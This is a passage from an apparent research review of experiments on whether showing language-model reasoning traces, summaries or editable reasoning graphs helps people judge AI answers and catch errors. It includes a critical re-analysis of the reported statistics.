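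The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, a clear difference for groups of this size. The full-trace group also used a different model, so this result doesn't establish that long traces confuse people. OpenAI shows only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model with visible traces. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing than the other's. The models also wrote their replies live, so some participants may have received better or worse answers than the researchers' screening suggested.

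The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues meant it to make participants think before they saw the AI's answer, and argue that it should have improved their scores. But it also let them continue without seeing the answer.

The researchers point out that the comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner because both groups used the same model. But only the summary group was asked, after every problem, to rate how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer. Answering these questions ten times may have affected how people in that group later rated their trust.

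Usability and workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People with full traces solved the fewest problems but still gave the interface a usability score of 76, well above the usual average of 68. Like everyone else, they thought they had solved about eight problems, so they overestimated their performance by more because they had solved fewer.

No display helped people recognise which of their own answers were right. The area under the curve, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.59 with answers alone, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces, where 0.5 is guessing. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.34, all worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

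Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed the displays and took this as a sign that they were doing well. Both reasoning groups rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting than the answer-only group did. People who rated its appeal higher overestimated their own scores more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who thought they had done well may have rated the chatbot more generously. Ratings of trust and appeal were also correlated at 0.65, which makes their effects hard to separate.

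Participants described using the same display for very different purposes. In the full-trace group, 35% took most of their answers from the AI, and 21% formed an answer first and compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%. One person with full traces asked the model to "dumb it down", in effect requesting a summary.

### Traces for problems people could not solve

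Palod and colleagues recorded whether people accepted each right and wrong answer. As the first section described, they gave high-school graduates eight exam problems that most could not solve, and the AI's answers to half of them were wrong. Each correct judgment of an AI answer earned a bonus of $0.25. There were five groups of 25 people. All groups saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and four also saw one of the following:

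- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace, written by a smaller model
- an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by another model
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards by another model.

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The acceptance rates below come from their results. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated with the formulas from the section on reliance.

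| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The figures for traces do not fit the researchers' description. Acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, to 75%, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. If traces had only made people readier to accept answers, discrimination (d′) would have stayed at 0.16, and people would have accepted about 70% of wrong answers. The lower value of c shows that people with traces were readier to accept answers, but they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was about as good as with arguments for and against, the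 display that the researchers recommend.

The researchers also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments for and against. These results contradict the researchers' statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust. A footnote attributes the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which may well be true but does not explain the contradiction.

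These results don't prove that traces help. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18. The difference in d′ of 0.42 between traces and answers alone has a standard error of about 0.26 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The change in acceptance of wrong answers could plausibly range from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. These ranges are probably too narrow because they treat every judgment as independent, although each person made eight judgments and everyone saw four of the same problems.

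The differences between the displays are even less certain. Showing traces and showing arguments for and against differ by 0.04 in d′, with a standard error of about 0.26, so we cannot tell from this experiment which is better. Showing reasoning probably did not harm discrimination here and may have improved it.

### How people used the traces

The displays seemed to help only with problems that people could not solve immediately. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, participants correctly judged 47.4% of the AI's answers when shown the answer alone, 51.8% with summaries, 61.7% with traces and 64.0% with arguments for and against. On problems they said they could not solve, the figures were 46.7%, 57.0%, 58.9% and 56.7%, in the same order. On problems they said they could solve immediately, the answer-only group did best, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% for the trace group,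 but these last figures are unreliable because few participants could solve the problems.

After each problem, participants said whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants who saw traces accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Combining these rates with the published accuracy and false-trust figures gives separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

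| Participants' view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They told right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful, and 56% of those traces accompanied wrong answers. A confusing trace may therefore have served as a useful warning, or people may have first decided the answer was wrong and then called the trace unhelpful.

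Experts may use reasoning in the same way. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because of faults such as circular logic. In 49 of them, they also declined to rank its final output first. This is sensible if bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers, but the reasoning would not alert physicians to a wrong answer if it looked sound.

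### Arguments for and against an answer

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. People who saw traces were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were more willing to accept answers overall. Arguments on both sides may therefore be the better display if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, although the 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted is well within sampling error.

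To produce these arguments, the researchers gave a model the problem and R1's answer, and asked for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, each in no more than 250 words. The model had to give both whether or not R1 was right. In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument in favour worked through the calculation. The argument against listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the answer.

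A careful reader could take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the objections might point to the actual error. This could explain why the display seemed to help, but it depends on whether the second model can find real errors. If it cannot, readers will see two arguments of similar quality and have little basis for choosing.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar display with 80 people in five groups. Participants judged whether claims about topics such as Neptune's moons were true. With no help, they were right 59% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT raised this to 74% and passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%, although reading the passages took two and a half times as long.

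ChatGPT's explanations helped people judge claims when it was right but misled them when it was wrong. People who read the explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was right and 35% when it was wrong, compared with 61% and 49% for people without help. Showing arguments on both sides significantly reduced this overreliance, but people were no more accurate overall than with the Wikipedia passages.

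The result is only partly comparable with that of Palod and colleagues because the earlier experiment hid ChatGPT's own verdict from people who saw both sides, while the later one showed everyone the AI's answer. Hiding the verdict could by itself have reduced overreliance.

### Flawed steps and confident wording

People may also respond to the quality of the reasoning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing the Reasoning* with 68 people, who each asked a simulated chatbot six factual questions. Three answers came with sound reasoning and three with reasoning that contained a deliberate error. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant sentence or neither.

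One example question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot correctly answers no with either version of the reasoning. In the flawed version, it first places Miami in California, then states that the city is on the Atlantic and concludes that it is not on the West Coast.

| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Trust in the system (1–5) | Answers accepted | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
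|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 3.87 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 3.64 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Confident sentence | 4.14 | 3.95 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No such sentence | 3.97 | 3.76 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Hesitant sentence | 3.75 | 3.55 | 84% | 5.31 |

Errors in the reasoning significantly lowered trust and acceptance, so people paid some attention to the steps. But the effect was modest for errors that most adults could spot, like the one about Miami, and people still accepted 86% of the answers. They may have already known the answers and accepted them despite the reasoning, which would be reasonable. In the Miami example, the answer was correct, so rejecting it because of the flawed reasoning would have been a mistake.

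The wording of the final sentence had a larger effect than the error in the reasoning. Changing that sentence from hesitant to confident raised trust in the information by 0.39 points and acceptance by 12 percentage points, while correcting the reasoning raised them by 0.28 points and 8 percentage points. The researchers assigned confident and hesitant sentences to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so participants could not use the wording to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

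The researchers also varied whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. Timing made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Many of these participants wrote that they check the AI's reasoning, as people often say in interviews about AI. One liked seeing the steps because they showed "where the bad information was coming from". Some said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them more wary, even when the answer seemed right. The ratings only partly support these comments, because participants accepted many answers after reading flawed reasoning.

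Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning. Their experiment cannot show this, because every version included reasoning. It shows that people trust sound reasoning more than flawed reasoning, but not whether they trust either one more than an answer without reasoning.

### Where the experiments agree and conflict

The experiments agree most clearly that displayed reasoning can raise trust or acceptance even when the AI is no more accurate. Trust also rose with more explanation in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), averaging 3.41 out of 5 when the AI only recommended accepting or rejecting a piece of code, 3.77 when it added reasons, and 3.99 when it also explained and highlighted individual lines. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and its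 visible "thinking" affected how much they trusted it and how empathetic they found it. Such conversations often have no correct answer that could show whether the trust was justified.

The experiments seem to conflict over whether showing reasoning improves people's decisions. Showing it reduced the benefit of people's own knowledge in the hiring task, made no difference to how many logic problems people solved when they saw summaries, and may have improved judgments of the exam answers. The conflict comes partly from the measures. Chen, Gao and Liang's agreement figures and Fernandes and colleagues' trust ratings both combine right and wrong answers, so neither could have shown trust rising only for right answers.

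*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more puzzling conflict. The study also used law school admission test questions with GPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong, and had 20 people per group. "Recovery" below means rejecting a wrong AI answer and finding the right one.

| Display | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Questions solved |
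|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by GPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations helped people use its right answers and correct its wrong ones. This is the strongest result in favour of displayed reasoning, but Fernandes and colleagues found no gain from summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, with more than nine times as many people per group. Cohen and colleagues' participants may have had more room to improve. Those who saw only answers did worse than the AI, which got 60% right, while the answer-only group in the other experiment already did better than its AI. An explanation written for a reader may also be clearer than a summary of the model's reasoning. Chance differences between participants could have contributed too, since Cohen and colleagues had only 20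 people per group.

Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit for visual puzzles. In one of their experiments, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation as text or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. People may find it easier to check a written argument about a written problem than a description of shapes.

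How much the reasoning is edited may also matter. Participants in the hiring task read only reasons that supported the AI's decision, whereas DeepSeek R1's raw traces contained doubts and repeated checks, which may have helped people notice when the model was having difficulty. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, d′ was higher with traces than with summaries or one-sided arguments, but the differences are too small, given the number of participants, to support a firm conclusion.

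The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that some of the AI's errors were easier to notice than others. In the hiring task, the AI's reasoning could be sound and its recommendation still wrong, because it had no information about the candidate's personality fit. Participants could not find this problem by checking the steps, so they had to remember what was missing. In the Miami example, the error was in the text and contradicted common knowledge. The Hubble trace falls between these cases because its error is on the screen, but only a reader who knows or looks up the launch date will notice it.

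## Can people find errors in the reasoning they are shown?

People can reject an answer because of its reasoning only if they notice that the reasoning is wrong. Researchers test whether people notice errors by inserting one known flaw into reasoning they have checked and consider sound, then asking people whether it contains an error or where the error is. With the Hubble question, for example, a researcher could take a trace with the correct launch year, change 1990 to 1992, and carry the change through to the answer.

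Planting errors in some traces and leaving others unaltered gives every trace a known correct response, which is hard to establish for models' natural errors. A study also needs the unaltered traces to measure false alarms, or reports of errors in sound reasoning, because a person who reports an error in every trace will catch all of the planted ones. Discrimination (d′) takes into account both the rate of detected errors and the rate of false alarms.

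Researchers plant errors in the reasoning after the model has finished writing it, so the errors never influenced the model. Planting errors therefore tests whether people can judge if the reasoning in a text is sound, but not whether they can tell if the text is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Omissions, contradictions and hallucinations

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 800 American crowd workers each judged one case. Each case included a picture and short description of a social situation, an AI's reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

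GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and two people checked that it had no errors. The researchers then created a flawed version by altering a sentence that mattered for the verdict. For an omission, they deleted the sentence. For a contradiction, they rewrote it to conflict with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the flawed versions and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

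| Reasoning | Error reported | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. People could tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. But they missed about a third of the contradictions and hallucinations, and six in ten of the omissions, even though the first question asked directly about errors.

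People's error reports also depended on the AI's verdict, which matched the source benchmark's label in half of the cases and was the opposite in the other half. People reported errors in 4% of clean chains with a matching verdict and 27% of those with the opposite verdict. For chains with contradictions, the figures were 55% and 82%. Disliking the conclusion made people more likely to report an error, but no better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For omissions, d′ was 1.25 with matching verdicts and 0.56 with opposite ones.

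Some of the 27% may not be mistakes, because "clean" here means only that an argument has none of the three planted kinds of error. An argument for a verdict that most people reject may well rest on a moral premise they also reject, and they could reasonably call that premise an error.

### Whether trust ignores the errors

Park and colleagues conclude that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with error reports. The researchers interpret the negative correlation as a sign that people trust flawed reasoning without examining it. But the correlation would also be negative if people examined the reasoning and trusted the system less when they found a flaw.

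The ratings for flawed chains support this second explanation. People who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99, while people who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains. It seems that people respond to the errors they notice but miss many. Park and colleagues similarly write that people who miss an error rely on the system as though the reasoning had none.

The gap of 1.13 points probably overstates the effect of noticing an error. People who disagreed with the verdict had a reason both to report an error and to distrust the system. Everyone also answered the error question first, and people who had just reported an error may have lowered their trust rating to be consistent. The averages in the table avoid both problems because the researchers chose which chains to alter. In those averages, a hallucination lowered trust by 1.01 points, a contradiction by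 0.90 and an omission by 0.37.

Park and colleagues are right that the verdict affected trust more than the reasoning steps did. Trust averaged 3.10 when contradictory reasoning led to a matching verdict and 1.97 when clean reasoning led to the opposite verdict. These ratings may be reasonable, since the question was about trusting the system with similar judgments, and a verdict that seems morally wrong is a good reason not to. But they also mean that a supervisor who likes the conclusion may keep trusting a system whose reasoning is faulty.

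Omissions were the errors most likely to leave people relying on flawed reasoning. In 27.5% of omission cases, participants missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. Omissions are also worst in the paper's appendix, but the exact figures are doubtful because the appendix gives 42% and 35% for omissions under the two kinds of verdict, which cannot average 27.5%.

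### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust hardly changed, averaging 2.56 for hedged chains and 2.70 for both neutral and confident ones. However, a confident final sentence raised trust in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

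Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. However, the three percentages appear to include clean chains, since they average 46%, close to the 47.6% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58.2% average for the three flawed kinds. If so, the drop in error reports could mean that confident wording makes people less willing to report any error, real or not. The researchers do report that the effect was strongest for omissions, so confident wording may also have hidden some real flaws. Separate false-alarm rates for each tone would distinguish these explanations.

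### Why missing steps are hard to notice

An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail because it isn't on the screen, so the reader has to know what should have been there. People generally detect what is present more easily than what is absent, a tendency psychologists call the feature-positive effect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) uses the term "omission neglect" for the difficulty of noticing that important information is missing.

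In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) measured how often 100 people reading bar charts mentioned what was absent. Each chart compared an unnamed place with either the world average or several example countries or regions, and some categories were missing or tiny for that place. For example, it might get most of its energy from gas and none from hydropower. When the researchers asked only how the place compared, 30.7% of answers mentioned an absence if the chart showed the world average, and 50.0% did if it showed the examples. When they asked what seemed to be missing, the figures rose to 88.0% and 91.3%, respectively.

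This suggests that people can find omissions when they look for them. But the second question implied that something was missing, and every chart did have an omission, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Also, people who don't mention an omission may have noticed it but thought it unimportant.

Park and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake when they gave an AI judge the same task with three different instructions.

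| Instruction to the AI judge | Omissions found | False alarms on clean chains | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Same task, with the three kinds of error defined | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The judge was much better at finding omissions when it was given a definition of one. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises increased its tendency to report omissions more than its ability to tell whether one was there. Human participants were asked only the first, general question, so their 39.4% may underestimate what people could do with a definition, which this experiment did not test.

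Participants may also have had good reason not to report some of the omissions. People routinely leave out steps that their listeners can supply, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found some missing steps too obvious to mention. The picture and description remained on the screen, so participants could often see the fact that had been removed from the reasoning.

Errors are harder to find in a summary of the reasoning than in the full trace. A summary omits most of the trace by design, so when a step is missing, readers cannot tell whether the trace also lacked it.

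It is less certain how often models' own reasoning has harmful omissions. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label errors in the reasoning of six models and found that omissions were the most common. But GPT-5.2 labelled errors in only 19% to 26% of its own reasoning chains, depending on the prompt that produced them, and the same labelling instructions gave false alarms on 20% of error-free chains. Many of the labelled errors may therefore not have been real.

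### Six formats for the same solution

The way a model lays out its reasoning may make errors easier or harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 students, using GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. Two of the formats were a direct answer and plain step-by-step reasoning. Plan-and-Solve states a plan and then carries it out, Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts applies a general template for that type of problem. The sixth format was a set of five sampled solutions with a majority vote.

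In the error task, each student saw one problem in all six formats, some of which contained a planted error. "Errors located" below covers the cases where a student pointed to a step in a flawed trace, and gives the share in which that step contained the error. The second column gives the number of students who found each format most helpful overall. Five other students saw no difference.

| Format | Most helpful | False alarms | Errors located | Would rely on it (1–5) |
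|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 11 (22%) | 2/26 (7.7%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 4.04 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 5/26 (19.2%) | 12/21 (57.1%) | 3.88 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 5/24 (20.8%) | 19/21 (90.5%) | 3.52 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 4/23 (17.4%) | 12/23 (52.2%) | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 3/24 (12.5%) | 15/25 (60.0%) | 3.32 |
| Five solutions and a vote | 0 (0%) | 13/104 (12.5%) | 30/41 (73.2%) | 3.37 |

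The researchers conclude that students preferred structured formats but that plain step-by-step reasoning was better for checking. The raw counts support only part of this. Plan-and-Solve beat plain reasoning by two votes, and the difference in false alarms, five against two, could easily be chance (p is about 0.4 on Fisher's exact test). The difference in locating errors is more convincing (p is about 0.004), although it compares the best format with one of the worst, chosen from 15 possible pairs.

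The results also don't show that simpler formats are generally better. Students located errors almost as well with Least-to-Most, which is highly structured, as with plain reasoning, and did much worse with the direct answer, which has the least structure.

Students' opinions about specific tasks were also more accurate than their overall preferences. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 students chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose plain reasoning, and only five chose Plan-and-Solve. Students located errors best with Least-to-Most and plain reasoning. Asking about a particular task may therefore be more informative than asking which display people like best.

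In every format, students flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed traces, far more than Park and colleagues' participants did. Several features of the study made the task easier:

- The traces averaged about four steps. In contrast, Chen and colleagues asked a participant to diagnose a trace with 97 steps when they tested an interactive display for finding errors.
- Students saw the same problem six times, so they could find an error by comparing versions.
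- The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, with no omissions.
- A student who answered "I cannot determine" counted as having flagged an error.

The students came from university courses taught by one of the researchers, so they may be better at such problems than the public. In the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts formats, so the results for these two formats come from a different mix of problems. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain reasoning and Plan-and-Solve.

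### When nobody asks about each answer

Both experiments asked participants to judge specific pieces of reasoning for errors, which most AI users never do. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a more natural test by Tiffany Li and her collaborators. They built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 learners could consult an online textbook or a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for using a button under each response to report problems.

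On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. These learners were beginners reading a chatbot's answers, not reasoning traces, so the 15% is not directly comparable with the rates above. But it suggests that studies that ask participants about every case overestimate how many errors people catch in ordinary use.

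Some learners checked a response only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves time for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict.

Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. High trust may have discouraged checking, which would support Park and colleagues' interpretation. Alternatively, catching errors may have lowered learners' trust. Both could be true, and an experiment that measured trust before and after each error could separate the two effects.

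### Which steps led to which

A supervisor who finds an error may also want to know what it affected. In Lim and colleagues' study, students who pointed to a step in a flawed trace said in 97% of cases that the error changed the final answer. That is a sensible inference from the logic of the trace, but a model's answer does not necessarily depend on the steps a reader would expect.

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, participants read solutions to school math problems and tried to pick the step whose deletion would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Each participant answered 50 questions, and each question showed how the later sentence would have begun without the crucial step.

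The average score was reliably above chance, but only by about two correct answers out of 50. The best participant answered 48% of the questions correctly. Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and taking longer over a question did not help. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, but that step was the right answer on only 40% of those questions.

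The average combines a score of 37.8% on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 with one of 20.9% on reasoning from Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. The below-chance score suggests that participants followed cues that pointed to the wrong steps in Qwen3's reasoning, rather than simply being confused by the text. With about 25 questions per model, though, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

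In one question, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this doubt depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price, but the model still wrote it when the researchers removed that calculation. When they instead deleted the opening words "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to the total cost. In another question, participants correctly identified that a sentence dividing 16 by 4 depended on an earlier one about calculating 25% of 16. People seem to identify these dependencies well only when they follow the logic of the problem.

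AI judges also have difficulty with a similar task. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that substantially changed the probability of the final answer. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one. The text apparently contains only part of the information needed, which limits how much more careful reading can help. A reader can identify a false line, but to learn whether the answer depended on it, they would have to correct the line and have the model continue from there.

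## Do interfaces for inspecting and editing reasoning deserve their high ratings?

Several research groups have built interfaces that let people step through a model's reasoning, rearrange it or change it before the model continues. Users mostly rate these interfaces well above plain text, which is good evidence that people prefer them. But only some of the studies checked whether people caught more errors, and none reports whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

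### Editing a trace as a graph

The largest gains in ratings come from Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*. Their software prompts a language model to write its reasoning in steps and draws each step as a box, with arrows from one box to the next. The colour of a box shows whether the step is, for example, a premise or an inference. Its size or border can show how probable the model found the words in that step. Users can then do three things:

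- **Flag** a step as wrong. The box stays on the screen, but the software leaves its text out of later prompts to the model.
- **Prune** a step, which deletes it and everything after it on that path.
- **Graft** a new step, which the user writes, onto a step they accept.

After a graft, the software sends the model the accepted steps up to that point, plus the user's new step, and prompts it to continue.

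In one example, the question is how many legs are on a farm after a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. The model correctly worked out that 9 cows have 36 legs and 31 chickens have 62, and reached a total of 98 in step 7. In step 8 it added two legs for the farmer, and in step 9 it answered 100. The user pruned step 8, which also removed step 9, and accepted 98. The correction took less than 15 seconds.

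Pruning worked well here because nothing useful came after the mistake. For ordinary step-by-step text, the graph is a chain in which each step points to the next, so the arrows show the order of the steps but not which steps depend on which. Pruning step 3 would also delete the number of cows' legs in step 5, which has nothing to do with the chickens in step 3. Chen and colleagues built a display that does show dependencies. When one of their 16 participants clicked on the answer, the display highlighted the steps that led to it, and she followed them back to the original error.

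### Why people trusted the editable graph more

Pather and colleagues compared Vis-CoT with an ordinary trace. Users could read the ordinary trace, but then could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 65.5 | 88.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers, school math | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Correct answers, yes-or-no questions | 79.5% | 94.1% |
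| Correct answers, planning tasks | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Average time per task | 411 seconds | 285 seconds |

The usability score rose from slightly below average to a level that people typically describe as "excellent".

Some of the additional trust may be warranted, because the share of wrong final answers on the math problems fell from about 25% to 8%. But participants also said they were confident because they had checked the reasoning and often written part of it. The trust score therefore partly reflects people's trust in their own work, which makes it hard to interpret. For example, someone who removed the farmer's legs from the model's count has good reason to trust the answer of 98, but not to trust the model.

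The averages also don't show how much people trusted the 8% of answers that were still wrong. Pather and colleagues acknowledge that users might steer the model towards a wrong answer they already believed. Those users would probably trust the result more than anyone, and their high ratings would count as a success in the study.

The comparison favoured Vis-CoT because users of the ordinary trace could not correct anything. A person who noticed that the trace had wrongly counted the farmer's legs would know that the answer was 98, but could only accept 100 or request a new solution. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from letting people fix mistakes they could have found in either display. The restriction may also have lowered the ordinary trace's ratings. One participant compared getting a wrong answer from it to "hitting a brick wall". It would have been fairer to compare Vis-CoT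 with an ordinary chat, in which the user could reply that the farmer doesn't count.

The study randomly divided 24 participants from a local university between Vis-CoT and the control conditions. Pather and colleagues report no significance tests for the ratings and no measure of their spread. The 1.8-point trust gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is very uncertain.

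It is also unclear how many problems the accuracy figures cover. The researchers write that they used the official test set, which has 1,319 math problems. At almost five minutes each, solving all of them with Vis-CoT would have taken more than 100 hours, so participants probably worked on only a fraction.

### Feeling in control and following the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the unfair comparison by letting people edit the reasoning in both conditions. Sixteen participants each used two interfaces for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. One interface showed DeepSeek R1's reasoning as text, and the other, Hippo, arranged it as a tree of topics and subtopics. Hippo also paused when the reasoning depended on something only the user could know, such as their budget for a trip, and prompted the user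 for it.

| Rating (1–7) | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Ability to make sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

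Pang and colleagues report the first four differences as significant. But they tested nine ratings, which makes a chance finding more likely. After a standard correction for this (Holm's method), only the gains in control and sense-making remain significant, so the evidence for an increase in confidence is weak.

The pauses may have contributed more to the sense of control than the editing tools. Every participant responded to Hippo's questions, but they rarely edited the tree unprompted. One participant knew that they could edit the plain text but not where to start. The pauses also had a drawback, because another participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model was not very good.

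The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether people's confidence was justified. The researchers also did not test whether participants could name the assumptions they felt more aware of. Seven people were more cautious with Hippo and seven were less cautious, a split that the average for caution does not show. One of the less cautious participants explained that after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to follow their feedback.

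Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the response. A second model finds these links by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues point out that a link does not mean one text caused the other. Users could easily mistake the highlighting for a faithful account of how the model produced its response.

In *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an editable graph for planning tasks, and trust was higher than with an ordinary chat. The graph shows users their own goals and constraints, so their trust in it may again be partly trust in themselves.

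People can also like a display they cannot edit. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) presented DeepSeek R1's reasoning to 18 people as raw text, as a timeline and as blocks that expand to show more detail. For the timeline and the blocks, another model had sorted the steps into phases, such as exploring and checking, and summarised each phase. Participants gave the visual displays a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10, compared with 4 for the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred a visual display. They found the timeline significantly easier to use than the raw text, and the blocks significantly less demanding.

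The visual displays also seemed to help people understand what the model had done. Participants using them wrote somewhat better summaries of its strategy and were far better at estimating how much of the reasoning consisted of checking, with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points compared with 14.6 for the raw text. But the displays printed that share on the screen, so the difference in accuracy mainly reflects participants reading the figure there.

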